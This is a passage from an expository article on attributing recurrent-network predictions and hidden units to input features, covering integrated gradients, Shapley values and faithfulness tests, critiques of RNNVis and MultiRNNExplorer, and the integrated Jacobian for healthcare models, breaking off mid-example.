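# Which input features drive each latent dimension of a sequence model, and how they explain its predictions over time

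## Hidden states, feature influence and faithfulness

A sequence model makes predictions from ordered data, such as the words of a sentence or a patient's hourly blood pressure readings. Most sequence models today are neural networks. A network turns its input into a vector of numbers, called its latent state, and predicts from that vector. Each number in the vector is a latent dimension, or unit. Nobody assigns the units a meaning in advance, so someone who wants to know why a network raised a sepsis alarm has to work out afterwards which inputs mattered, and perhaps also what each unit responds to.

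Shickel and Rashidi (2020), in *Sequential Interpretability*, describe sequential data as ordered samples with one or many values per time step. An input feature is a named quantity, such as heart rate, with a value at every step. Their review found that most research on explaining neural networks had dealt with images, and comparatively little with text, time series and other ordered data. Sequences pose a difficulty that images do not, because each feature recurs over time and the model retains some information about its earlier values.

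The simplest network that does this is the recurrent network. At each time step t it combines its previous latent state with the new input:

h_t = f(W h_(t−1) + V x_t)

The vector x_t holds the feature values at time t, and h_t is the latent state, called the hidden state in a recurrent network. W and V are weight matrices learned in training, and f is a fixed nonlinear function such as tanh, which maps each sum to a value between −1 and 1. The network computes its prediction from h_t, usually through one more layer of weights. A blood pressure reading from hour 3 can affect the prediction at hour 10 only through the seven hidden-state updates in between.

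A long short-term memory network (LSTM) adds a separate memory vector and learned gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much memory the network erases, writes and passes on at each step. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) works similarly but has fewer gates and no separate memory vector. An autoencoder learns to compress its input into a latent vector and rebuild the input from that vector, and its parts may or may not be recurrent.

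### Three questions about influence

Someone who asks which features matter may want to know which features affect a particular unit, which units affect the prediction, or which features affect the prediction. In their review, Shickel and Rashidi make a related distinction between network analysis, which characterises the inputs that individual neurons or layers have learned to identify, and saliency methods, which connect time steps to the predicted label and focus less on what happens inside the network.

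The top features of a network's important units do not necessarily explain its prediction, because a feature's effects through different units can cancel. For example, ignoring time, suppose a network has two units, a = 3x_1 + x_2 and b = 3x_1, and predicts y = a − b. Both units affect the prediction, and x_1 has the largest weight in each. But y = x_2, so changing x_1 does not change the prediction.

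The opposite error is to overlook a feature whose small effects on many units add up to a large effect on the prediction. Suppose 100 units each depend on their own feature and a shared one, u_j = 2x_j + x_0, and the prediction is the sum of the units. The shared feature x_0 ranks second for every unit, so a report that lists only the top feature per unit omits it. Yet raising x_0 by one raises the prediction by 100, while raising any other feature by one raises it by 2.

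The correct combination is the chain rule of calculus:

∂y/∂x_i = Σ_j (∂y/∂u_j) · (∂u_j/∂x_i)

The sum includes every unit and keeps the sign of each term. An explanation that lists only a few features for a few units leaves out terms, and their total has to be measured for each model.

### Input time and prediction time

"Importance over time" can mean two things. Consider the influence of feature i at input time s on the prediction at time t. If t is fixed and s varies, the scores show which input times influenced a single prediction, such as which hours of the past day led to an alarm at midnight. If t varies, they show how the explanation changes as the sequence goes on, such as whether temperature overtakes heart rate as the main driver between Monday and Friday. Shickel and Rashidi's "sequential saliency" is the first kind, applied to the final prediction.

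A feature's influence can look different when plotted by input time than when plotted by prediction time. Consider a one-unit model with h_t = 0.5 h_(t−1) + x_t, where the prediction is h_t. A reading from time s has weight 0.5^(t−s) in the prediction at time t, so the readings from hours 10, 9 and 7 have weights 1, 0.5 and 0.125 in the prediction at hour 10. These weights rise steeply towards the present when plotted by input time. The feature's total weight, plotted by prediction time, is almost flat after the first few hours because the model applies the same update at every step. In trained recurrent networks, saliency can similarly fade for early inputs, even when those inputs matter.

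A model with 40 features that predicts every hour for a day yields 12,000 scores, since the prediction at hour t uses 40t inputs. A common way to condense them is to keep a small subset of features at each prediction time and compare successive subsets. Their overlap is the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features across both. For example, {A, B, C} and {A, B, D} share two of four distinct features, so their overlap is 2/4. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people had marked the supporting evidence, used the same ratio to compare the passages a model selected with those people had marked.

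The effect of a swap on the overlap depends on subset size. One swap lowers the overlap to 0.5 in a subset of three, but only to 9/11, or about 0.82, in a subset of ten. A high overlap also doesn't show that a method is faithful to the model, since a method that listed A, B and C at every step, whatever the model did, would score 1.

### Saliency, integrated gradients and Shapley values

An attribution is a score for how much a feature or unit contributed to a chosen output. Gradient saliency, the kind that takes the least computation, is the derivative ∂F/∂x_i, the rate at which the output F changes when feature i changes very slightly and the other features stay fixed. It can miss a feature's contribution because a function can be flat at the input and steep on the way there. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1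 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. The gradient at x = 2 is zero, so saliency gives x a score of zero even though it is the only input.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, measures each feature against a baseline x', a reference input that stands for the absence of information. It adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

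IG_i(x) = (x_i − x'_i) · ∫₀¹ [∂F(x' + α(x − x')) / ∂x_i] dα

The variable α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, and in practice a sum over 20 to 300 points replaces the integral. In the flat example the gradient is 1 for half of the path and 0 for the rest. Its average is 1/2, the feature has moved by 2, and the attribution is 1, which is exactly the change in output. This is no accident. Integrated gradients satisfy completeness,

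Σ_i IG_i(x) = F(x) − F(x'),

because gradients accumulated along a path account for the whole change between its ends.

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not the baseline they are measured against, and changing the baseline can change the attributions entirely. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of F = x_1 · x_2 at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), each feature receives 1/2, but with the baseline (1, 0), x_1 receives 0 and x_2 receives 1. Both results are valid for the comparison they make. The choice matters in a hospital because a blood pressure of zero describes no living patient, and comparing a patient with the population average answers a different question from comparing them with their own first reading.

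Sundararajan and colleagues also claimed that their method is the only one that satisfies a short list of axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that others later published counterexamples to this claim. Their paper, *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, characterises the method by different sets of axioms. The dispute does not affect the formula or its completeness.

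The same formula works for a latent dimension. Put the value of a unit in place of F, and the result is the integrated Jacobian: a table of features against units, in which the scores for each unit add up to that unit's change between baseline and input. This tells which features moved the unit, and nothing yet about the prediction. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, supplied the connection with a quantity they called conductance. For feature i and unit u it is

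Cond_i^u(x) = (x_i − x'_i) · ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂u) · (∂u/∂x_i) dα

Summing it over the features gives the unit's importance, and summing it over all units of a layer that every input must pass through gives the feature's integrated gradient. In a recurrent network, h_t is such a layer for the prediction at time t if that prediction depends only on h_t.

The two rates of change, of the hidden unit with the input and of the output with the hidden unit, must be multiplied at each point on the path before integrating. Suppose the input x goes from 0 to 1, the hidden units are u = min(2x, 1), which rises during the first half of the path, and v = max(2x − 1, 0), which rises during the second, and the output is F = u · v. The average rate of change of u with x is 1, and that of F with u is 1/4, so multiplying the averages credits u with 1/4. But F responds to u only in the second half, when u has stopped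 changing, so the conductance of u is 0 and v receives all the credit. In general, multiplying separate summaries of the two rates does not give the feature's influence, even when each summary is exact. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018) later proved that a unit's total conductance equals path integrated gradients computed on the hidden layer, which made it easy to calculate with standard software.

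Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games. The Shapley value of feature i is the average change in the output when feature i is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the features one at a time, starting with none present. Sundararajan and colleagues compare Shapley values with their own method, integrated gradients, on F = min(x_1, x_2), with the input (1, 3) and the baseline (0, 0). If x_1 is added first, the output stays at 0 until x_2 raises it to 1. In the other order, x_1 raises it to 1, so each feature gets 1/2. Integrated gradients give x_1 the whole 1, because x_1 is the smaller number all along the line from the baseline to the input and only the smaller number affects the minimum. Both pairs of scores are complete, and Sundararajan and colleagues conceded that preferring one over the other is somewhat subjective.

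Computing exact Shapley values requires the model's output for every combination of present and absent features, which Sarpong and Commey consider infeasible in general beyond about 20 features. SHAP methods estimate the values by sampling or by using the structure of particular models. All of these methods need a rule for what "absent" means. One rule fills in reference values regardless of the other features, and another averages over values consistent with the features still present. When features are correlated, as vital signs are, these rules can give different Shapley values for the same prediction.

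### Ranking features and choosing a subset

The few features with the highest attribution scores may not explain a prediction on their own. *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) shows why with hand-written models. One of them scores film reviews, returning 0.9 if the text contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0.

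For the review "The movie was good, it was actually nice", the score is 0.7, and the Shapley values are 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good". A minimal sufficient subset is a set of features that reproduces the prediction on its own and has no smaller part that does so. One such subset here contains only "nice", so "good" is redundant, but the Shapley ranking does not show this.

Their other review reads "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good", and scores 0.9. The Shapley values are 0.417 for "good", 0.367 for "nice" and 0.116 for "very", but the minimal sufficient subset is "very" and "good". Keeping the two top-ranked words, "good" and "nice", gives a score of only 0.7. The word "very" has no effect alone, but it is needed alongside "good" to reach 0.9. Sarpong and Commey point out more generally, citing counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen, that the Shapley axioms do not guarantee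 scores suitable for selecting subsets.

A minimal subset can also leave out features the model used. In a beer review from the same paper, a good smell and a bad taste cancel exactly, so the minimal subset contains only the words about appearance, although the model took all three aspects into account. Several subsets can give the same result, but many methods return only one. For "Tastes good, refreshing", a model that scores taste reaches the same result from "Tastes" with "good" as from "Tastes" with "refreshing".

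This last case is a problem for sequences, because a method that returned one pair at one time step and the other pair at the next would show an overlap of 1/3 even though the model's behaviour stayed the same. Neighbouring readings of a vital sign are often nearly identical, so ties of this kind are probably common in medical data. However, Camburu and colleagues used toy rules, so their examples don't show how often trained networks behave like this.

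### Faithfulness and its measures

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. They illustrate the difference with an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the explanations that highlight content words and make better decisions as a result, but they would learn nothing about how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. They also treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simpler than the model must leave something out.

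No instrument measures faithfulness directly. What researchers have is a handful of tests, most of which change something and watch the output. A deletion test replaces the highest-ranked inputs and records how far the prediction moves, usually against a control that replaces random ones. DeYoung and colleagues turned the idea into two formulas. With m(x) as the model's probability for the class it originally predicted, and r as the selected words,

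comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

A faithful selection should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the selected words lowers the score a lot, and low sufficiency, because keeping only those words lowers it little. If the explanation selects "nice" in the film review that scores 0.7, sufficiency is a perfect 0, but comprehensiveness is only 0.1 because "good" keeps the score at 0.6 after "nice" is removed. A low comprehensiveness score can thus mean either that the explanation picked the wrong word or that another word supports the same prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg trace this problem to an assumption behind such tests that the parts of an input contribute independently. Deletion can also produce inputs unlike anything in the training data.

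Another approach is to test whether an explanation method recovers a known answer. Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol by Bastings and colleagues, who plant a telltale word in the training texts, verify that the trained model relies on it, and then check whether the explanation ranks it near the top. Verifying this reliance is essential because a network trained on data with a known rule may have learned a different rule that works equally well.

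Intervention, the broadest of these tests, means changing an input or a latent dimension, rerunning the model and observing the effect. The change can be a deletion, but it can also replace a reading with another realistic one, or set a single unit to a chosen value while the rest of the network runs normally.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank methods differently. DeYoung and colleagues compared gradient scores with attention weights, which some networks use to average their hidden states across time steps. On each dataset, they used the same LSTM-based classifier for both methods. Gradients scored better on comprehensiveness on all seven datasets, but attention scored better on sufficiency on five of them. The margins on those five were only 0.009 to 0.015, so the sufficiency result is weak evidence for attention.

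Dhamdhere and colleagues found a larger reversal when they compared two attribution methods for hidden units, conductance and the simpler gradient times activation. They removed filters, which are groups of related units, one at a time from an image classifier and compared the drop in its score with each filter's attribution. The correlation was 0.92 for gradient times activation and 0.79 for conductance. But when they trained new classifiers on only the five top-ranked filters, those chosen by conductance gave 69% accuracy over four tasks, against 57% for those chosen by gradient times activation. They argue that the first test favours gradient times activation because removing one filter at a time is almost the same calculation as a gradient.

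Tomsett and colleagues, whose work Sarpong and Commey review, found that the method ranked highest by one faithfulness metric often came last by another. The problem is still open for language models. In the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) argues that no single metric is enough across tasks and contributes a framework for testing faithfulness tests.

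## Matching hidden units to words and sensor readings by their observed responses

One way to find out what a hidden unit responds to is to run the trained model on real data and record the unit's value at every step. This requires no gradients, baseline or altered inputs. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, used this method on LSTMs that read text one character at a time and predicted the next character. They coloured each character by the value of a single memory cell (one number in the LSTM's memory vector) and looked for patterns. In models of *War and Peace* and of the Linux source code, one cell started high on each new line and fell slowly until the line ended. Others switched on inside quotation marks or comments, or grew stronger as the code became more deeply indented. The quotation cell worked on passages of about 230 characters,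 although training had sent gradients back through only 100 characters.

Murdoch and Szlam (2017) pointed out in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks* that most cells are harder to interpret than these, and that their values often don't show which inputs mattered for a given output.

*LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016) presents a search tool for patterns across several hidden units. The user selects a phrase and a threshold, and the tool lists the units that stay above the threshold throughout the phrase, then finds other passages in which a similar set of units is on. In a model of *Wall Street Journal* text, every match for "a very marked improvement" was another noun phrase. Single units rarely had a readable meaning in text, apart from a few for quotes, brackets and commas. In a model of pop-song chords, however, one unit could stay on through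 a whole standard progression and switch off when it resolved. Strobelt and colleagues stress that the tool can only suggest hypotheses. They checked the noun-phrase pattern separately by projecting the on-off patterns of all annotated phrases onto a plane, and found that noun phrases and verb phrases separated.

With both methods, a person has to suspect a pattern before finding it. Two later systems, RNNVis and MultiRNNExplorer, instead compute a score for every pair of hidden unit and input.

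### RNNVis and the expected response to a word

RNNVis is the work of Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*. It measures how far the hidden state moves when the network reads a word, Δh_t = h_t − h_(t−1), and averages this over all the places where the word occurs:

s(x) = E(Δh_t | x)

Here x is the word's vector, and s(x), the expected response, has one entry per unit. The average is necessary because the same word can move a unit by different amounts, depending on the network's previous state. To explain unit i, RNNVis lists the m words with the largest absolute values of s(x)_i, where the user chooses m. For an LSTM, Ming and colleagues use the change in the memory vector instead of the change in the hidden state, because they regard the memory vector as the store of long-term information. They decided against gradients because,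 they argue, the gradients of a hidden state are very sensitive to the previous state.

Their justification for using Δh adapts a decomposition by Murdoch and Szlam. Suppose a classifier computes the score of class k from the last hidden state as u_k · h_T, where u_k is a vector of learned weights. If the state starts at zero, then

u_k · h_T = Σ_t u_k · (h_t − h_(t−1))

In this telescoping sum, every intermediate state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel and only h_T remains. The classifier then exponentiates the score to get a probability, which turns the sum into a product with one factor, exp(u_k · Δh_t), for each word. Ming and colleagues interpret this factor as the word's contribution to the class.

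The identity holds for any sequence of vectors that starts at zero, so it cannot show that the word at time t caused the change at time t. Some of the change is decay of the unit's previous state. For example, if the one-unit model from the previous section, h_t = 0.5 h_(t−1) + x_t, receives the inputs 1, 0 and 0, its states are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, so the changes are 1, −0.5 and −0.25. These changes add up to the final state of 0.25, but the first input contributed 0.25 to that state rather than 1, and the two zeros contributed nothing.

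Murdoch and Szlam had raised this problem with their own formula. Differences between successive memory states do not account for the later forget gates, which erase memory, and in their experience often gave high scores to words that did not matter. Their corrected version multiplies what each word wrote into memory by every later forget gate. In the example above, this gives 0.25, 0 and 0.

To compare the scores, Murdoch and Szlam extracted high-scoring phrases from a trained LSTM and classified new texts by searching for those phrases. On Yelp reviews, the LSTM itself reached 95.3% accuracy, while phrases from the corrected scores reached 86.5%, phrases from state differences 81.2% and phrases from gradients 65.0%. On single sentences from film reviews, state differences did slightly better than the corrected scores, with 77.4% against 76.2%. The Yelp reviews averaged 160 words, and they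 suggest that longer texts give more chances for false positives. RNNVis uses the uncorrected state differences.

Averaging over many occurrences of a word does not remove the decay. In the one-unit model, Δh_t = x_t − 0.5 h_(t−1), so a word's expected response is its own input minus half the average state that precedes it. Suppose "Hong" is a rare word with an input of 1, "Kong" always follows it, and all words except "Hong" have an input of 0. The expected response is then about 1 for "Hong" and −0.5 for "Kong". RNNVis would list "Kong" as the unit's second most important word, although it has no effect on the unit.

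The expected response also drops the weight u_k, so the list of words describes the unit alone and not its effect on the prediction.

### Clusters of words and units

Ming and colleagues found that nearly every word changes nearly every unit, and that a unit can respond strongly to many words. A list of words per unit is hard to survey when a layer has 600 units. RNNVis therefore links words to units in a network, where s(x)_i is the strength of the link between a word and unit i. Spectral co-clustering groups the words and units simultaneously, so that each group of units has a matching group of words. The strength of the link between a group of words and a group of units is the average strength of the links between their members.

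This average keeps the signs of the responses, so opposite responses can cancel and hide a relationship. In one of their LSTMs, units 48 and 123 both responded to verbs such as "buy" and "sell", but with opposite signs. If a group contained only two such units, with responses of equal size, its link to those verbs would be zero.

For their first case study, Ming and colleagues trained five two-layer language models on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. They measured performance by perplexity, the exponential of the average prediction loss, so lower is better. LSTMs with 200, 600 and 1,500 units per layer had test perplexities of 115.7, 93.5 and 88.0. A plain recurrent network and a GRU, each with 600 units per layer, had test perplexities of 119.9 and 116.4.

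In the smallest LSTM, split into ten clusters, prepositions such as "with", "for" and "by" fell into one group and modal verbs such as "would" and "could" into another. A third group mixed adjectives, determiners and pronouns, although many of the pronouns were words like "her" and "its", which also come before nouns. Since the model was not trained to recognise parts of speech, the grouping is good evidence that words with similar grammatical roles change its memory in similar ways. It is weaker evidence that particular units represent prepositions, because words with the same role also tend to follow similar words, and the expected response to a word includes the decay of the earlier words' effects.

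Ming and colleagues saw much larger responses in the plain network than in the LSTM with 600 units per layer. They suggested that the LSTM's small updates may help it retain information for longer. That may be right, but they compared the plain network's hidden state, whose values lie between −1 and 1, with the LSTM's memory vector, whose values are unbounded. The range of the GRU's responses was closer to the LSTM's, which they proposed might explain why GRUs and LSTMs perform similarly. Yet their own GRU's perplexity (116.4) was much closer to the plain network's (119.9) than to that of the LSTM of the same size (93.5).

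The second case study used a GRU with 50 units that classified Yelp reviews as positive or negative, with a test accuracy of 88.6%. Two clusters were enough to separate words such as "never" and "not" from words such as "love" and "awesome". Ming and colleagues then compared the sentence "I love the food, though the staff is not helpful" with one that had the same clauses in reverse order. At the word "though", the state moved further in the negative direction in the first sentence than in the second. They concluded that the network had learned to treat the word differently depending on context.

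The GRU's update rule allows a simpler explanation. A GRU computes its new state as (1 − z) h_(t−1) + z h̃_t, where z is a gate and h̃_t is the candidate state, so the state changes by z (h̃_t − h_(t−1)). Even if "though" produced the same gate and candidate in both sentences, the change would differ because the earlier state differs. In the first sentence, "though" follows praise for the food, so the state starts higher and would drop more.

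The most convincing result came from the absence of strong negative words such as "bad" and "worst" from the display, although they occurred in the data. The expert using the system suspected that the model handled negative reviews less well, and the training data did contain about three positive reviews for every negative one. After the team balanced the data and retrained the network, "rude", "worst" and "bad" appeared in the negative group, and test accuracy was 91.91%. The responses to "worst" and "excellent" were now nearly opposite across the units.

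The experts in both case studies co-wrote the paper. Ming and colleagues also interviewed four other people with machine-learning experience, who explored both review models and guessed which performed better. All four were right, though random guesses would all be right one time in sixteen. They found the system useful for debugging and explaining models, but one at first mistook the groups of units for layers of the network. The interviews bear on plausibility, in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. Ming and colleagues did not test whether adding or removing the listed words in a text changes the units' responses.

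### MultiRNNExplorer and the distance between distributions

Calculating an expected response requires an input that recurs exactly, as words do, but a pollution reading of 31.7 may never occur twice. *Visual Interpretation of Recurrent Neural Network on Multi-dimensional Time-series Forecast* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2020) therefore sorts readings into ranges. Its system, MultiRNNExplorer, explains networks that forecast air pollution at 16 monitoring stations in Hong Kong from hourly measurements.

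The inputs are measurements of pollutants, such as sulphur dioxide (SO2) and particles up to 2.5 and 10 micrometres across (PM2.5 and PM10), and of weather variables, such as wind speed and humidity. Shen and colleagues divided the area within 300 km of each station into 40 sub-regions, using five rings and eight directions, and averaged the measurements in each. An input feature might be "PM2.5, north-east, 100 km ring". They trained the models on data from 2015 to 2017 and analysed them on 8,375 test cases from 2018, nearly one for every hour of the year.

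For each feature, the system divides the data at the 25th and 75th percentiles into low, middle and high readings. It collects the values that a hidden unit takes in each group and compares them with the values the unit takes overall. The comparison uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance. For any number z, one can work out the share of the group's values that are no larger than z, and the same share for all the data. The KS distance is the largest gap between these two shares over every possible z. It is 0 when the distributions are identical. The strength of the relationship between unit j and feature f is the largest of the three distances:

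RS(j, f) = max(KS(all, low), KS(all, middle), KS(all, high))

Distances below a significance cut-off count as zero. Shen and colleagues took the idea of comparing distributions from *Deeply learned face representations are sparse, selective, and robust* (Sun, Wang and Tang, 2014), which plots the activations of units in a face-recognition network separately for each identity, or for attributes such as age and hair.

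For example, unit 92's response distributions differed clearly between low, middle and high PM2.5 but looked identical across the three ranges of SO2. Unit 93 responded more strongly to SO2 than to PM2.5. Shen and colleagues inferred that different units capture different features.

The groups depend only on the current reading, but the hidden state also reflects earlier ones. If a unit held the PM2.5 reading from six hours ago, its score for the current reading would depend on how closely the two readings resemble each other.

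To summarise the scores, the system describes each unit by its strengths across all features, and each feature by its strengths across all units. Shen and colleagues tried the co-clustering method from RNNVis, but its clusters were poorly separated because it pairs each group of features with exactly one group of units. They measured separation with the silhouette coefficient, which compares an item's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. Clustering features and units separately worked better. They chose 12 feature clusters, formed by repeatedly merging similar features, and 10 unit clusters, formed by k-means.

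### Limits and cut-offs of the distance

The KS distance can in general reach 1, but it can't here, because each group is part of the data it is compared with. Let p be the group's share of the data. Write G(z) for the share of the group's values that are no larger than z, R(z) for the same share in the rest of the data and F(z) for the share overall. Then

F(z) = p G(z) + (1 − p) R(z)

F(z) − G(z) = (1 − p) (R(z) − G(z))

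The difference between R and G is at most 1, so the distance is at most 1 − p. This maximum is 0.75 for the low and high groups, which each contain a quarter of the data, and 0.5 for the middle half.

This gives some kinds of response lower scores than others, even when the input determines them completely. A unit that switches on exactly when temperature is in its top quarter scores 0.75, while one that switches on exactly when temperature is in its middle half scores only 0.5, because all three comparisons give 0.5. Dividing each distance by 1 − p, which amounts to comparing the group with the rest of the data, would give both units a score of 1.

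The significance cut-off removes very little. For samples of size n_1 and n_2, Shen and colleagues use

cut-off = c · √((n_1 + n_2) / (n_1 n_2)), with c = √(−½ ln α)

With their usual significance level of α = 0.05, c is about 1.22. The standard two-sided test has α/2 inside the logarithm, which gives 1.36, but the difference doesn't matter in practice here. When the whole sample has n values and the group has n/4, the formula simplifies to 1.22 · √(5/n). The cut-off is 0.087 for n = 1,000 and 0.0087 for n = 100,000, which is about 1% of the largest possible distance. Large samples are easy to reach because the system pools every time step of every sequence. For example, 8,375 sequences of 12 steps each give 100,500 values.

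At that size, even a weak association counts as a relationship. The test also assumes that the two samples are independent of each other and that the values within each sample are independent. Neither assumption holds, because one sample is a subset of the other and pollution levels in one hour resemble those in the next. The size of the distance is more informative than whether it passes the test's threshold.

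### Correlated readings

In a GRU with extra layers before the output, PM2.5 and PM10 features always appeared in the same clusters. The domain expert explained that the two are highly correlated because they arise together. PM10 also includes PM2.5 by definition. Shen and colleagues treated such clusters as knowledge the model had learned, but the clusters may come from the data alone.

If PM2.5 and PM10 split the hours into the same high, middle and low groups, their distances would be identical for every unit, even if the network gave PM10 a weight of zero. Partial overlap has a similar effect. Suppose a unit switches on exactly when PM2.5 is in its top quarter, and ignores PM10. If 80% of the high-PM10 hours are also high-PM2.5 hours, the unit is on for 80% of the high-PM10 group and 25% of the data overall, so PM10 scores 0.55. In the example above, temperature scored only 0.5 even though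 it completely determined the unit.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, showed the same effect with Shapley values. Using survey data on 25,535 people, they trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index (BMI). When they calculated Shapley values from the correlations observed in the data, BMI received credit for the model's predictions even though it wasn't an input. When they broke the correlations by setting features independently, BMI's score was zero. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still distinguishes between these two approaches.

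Whether a feature ranking should use correlations between features depends on its purpose. In a loan model, Chen and colleagues replaced each applicant's top-ranked features with average values. The predicted risk of default fell far more when the ranking ignored correlations than when it used them. In a simulated drug-response study, where 40 of 1,000 genes determined the outcome, the ranking that used correlations found more of those 40. Explaining what a hidden unit computes calls for a ranking that ignores correlations, as in the loan model, but both RNNVis and MultiRNNExplorer give answers that reflect them.

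Shen and colleagues considered changing the inputs but decided against it, arguing that such methods usually take a lot of computing time and do not apply when features are correlated. The second reason has some force, because raising PM2.5 while holding PM10 fixed can produce a combination of readings that could never occur, and the network's response to it may reveal little about its normal behaviour. But correlation also makes observation ambiguous, because when two readings always move together, no amount of observed data can show which one a unit responds to. Where they sometimes diverge, one could at least compare the unit's values for high and low PM2.5 among hours with similar PM10. Shen and colleagues did not do this, nor did they switch off a unit to see whether the forecast changed.

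### The forecast's sensitivity during training and across hours

MultiRNNExplorer explains forecasts using the absolute value of gradient saliency for each feature at each input time. A feature with no effect on the model has a gradient of zero, so it scores zero even if it is correlated with a feature that does affect the model.

Shen and colleagues examined one recurrent model after 5, 40, 120 and 200 epochs, or passes through the training data. At epochs 5 and 40, the five most important features for forecasting PM2.5 were all PM2.5 and PM10 readings. Wind speed entered the top five by epoch 120, and more wind features joined it by epoch 200. SO2 also became important late in training. At epoch 5, only the last few hours of input mattered, but the model used more of the sequence at later epochs.

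The domain experts could explain each change. Nearby particle readings are the obvious predictors, wind carries pollution to Hong Kong from factories on the mainland, and SO2 reacts in the air to form particles. These explanations make it plausible that the model learned something real about the weather, but they don't make the ranking more trustworthy. The ranking comes from one training run, and another run might add the features in a different order.

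The models had the following errors on PM2.5, each with 100 hidden units:

| Model | Extra layers before the output | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent network | 0 | 5.31 ± 0.98 |
| LSTM | 0 | 4.81 ± 0.31 |
| GRU | 0 | 4.32 ± 0.51 |
| LSTM | 3 | 4.53 ± 0.53 |
| GRU | 3 | 4.25 ± 0.21 |

The domain experts had asked whether the task needed recurrent networks, since recent readings might contain everything useful. To answer this, Shen and colleagues compared gradients for PM2.5 in the north-eastern 100 km ring. In the plain network, the gradients were largest near the end of the input. In the GRU, they were also raised at the first three time steps, about a day before the forecast. Pollution and weather follow a daily cycle, so a reading from the same hour the day before may well be useful. Shen and colleagues concluded that the GRU retains information for longer, and noted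 that it had lower error.

The gradients support the claim that this GRU's forecasts are sensitive to older readings, but they do not establish that this sensitivity is why it forecasts better. The comparison covers one feature, and the error ranges of the GRU and the plain network overlap. Replacing the oldest readings and measuring the increase in error would have addressed the experts' question more directly.

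Feature importance also differed between cases, which a single ranking averaged over the year would not show. For heavily polluted hours in January 2018, the top ten features were wind speed, PM2.5 and PM10 readings. Several groups of features influenced the forecast in a representative heavily polluted case, but only nearby PM2.5 and PM10 at the last time step stood out in a representative case with low pollution that winter.

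### Later uses of observed responses

Researchers still name hidden units after their observed behavior. *Non-linear mechanical field reconstruction coupling recurrent neural networks* (2026) uses an LSTM with 64 hidden units to model a material under repeated loading. Some units stayed active throughout the sequence and others reacted briefly when the load changed direction, which suggested a division into "memory" and "event" neurons. The evidence is a heatmap averaged over the test set. Physical variables that record a material's history grow steadily under some loads and stay constant under others, but the paper acknowledges that most of the units do neither.

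Other work looks for patterns across all the units at once. *Discovering Chunks in Neural Embeddings for Interpretability* (2025) trained a small recurrent network on letter sequences in which ABCD recurred, sometimes among random letters. The hidden state followed a recognisable path whenever ABCD appeared. Once these paths were converted into symbols, a lookup table recovered the corresponding input patterns with perfect accuracy on the test set. The method does not require any single unit to have a meaning, but the sequences were artificial, and the result shows only that the state contains the pattern.

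*State Space Models Naturally Produce Time Cell and Oscillatory Behaviors* (2025) applies a stricter standard to single units. It examined 50 hidden units in a state space model, a recurrent network whose state follows a linear update rule, to see which were active at particular moments of a delay. It calculated each unit's activity curve twice, once from even-numbered trials and once from odd-numbered trials. A unit qualified only if the two curves correlated more strongly than 99% of 100 shuffled comparisons, and a "time cell" also had to carry more information about time than 99% of shuffled curves. The paper also checked the labels against the model's parameters. The starting values of the update rule give units with a higher index slower oscillations, and the observed activity followed this pattern.

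## Top features for each latent state in dementia-care and sepsis models

Derivatives avoid the ambiguity that correlated readings create when one only observes a unit's responses. Chen, Bijlani and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Differentiable Latent States for Healthcare Time-series Data*, use derivatives to list the most influential features for each unit in models of dementia care and sepsis. (They are a different team from the one that studied Shapley values and body mass index.)

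Chen and colleagues use "latent state" to mean a unit, which is one number in the latent vector. They assume that each unit compactly encodes a pattern formed by a few features. If so, the features that change a unit most should describe it, and the units that change the prediction most should point to the features behind that prediction. In a sequence model, repeating this analysis at every time step shows how a unit's description changes. The algorithm works on any model whose units are differentiable with respect to the inputs, including recurrent networks.

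### The integrated Jacobian for a pair of samples

The algorithm always compares two samples, a baseline x̂ and another sample x. For feature i and unit s, the integrated Jacobian is

j_(i,s) = (x_i − x̂_i) · ∫₀¹ [∂z_s/∂x_i at x̂ + λ(x − x̂)] dλ

This is the formula for integrated gradients with the unit z_s in place of the prediction. *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples* (Crabbé, Imrie and colleagues, 2021) introduced it as part of a method for explaining one patient's latent vector as a weighted mixture of other patients' vectors. The scores for a unit sum to its total shift, z_s − ẑ_s.

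Consider a model with three features and two units:

z_1 = x_1 · x_2 + x_3

z_2 = x_2 − x_3

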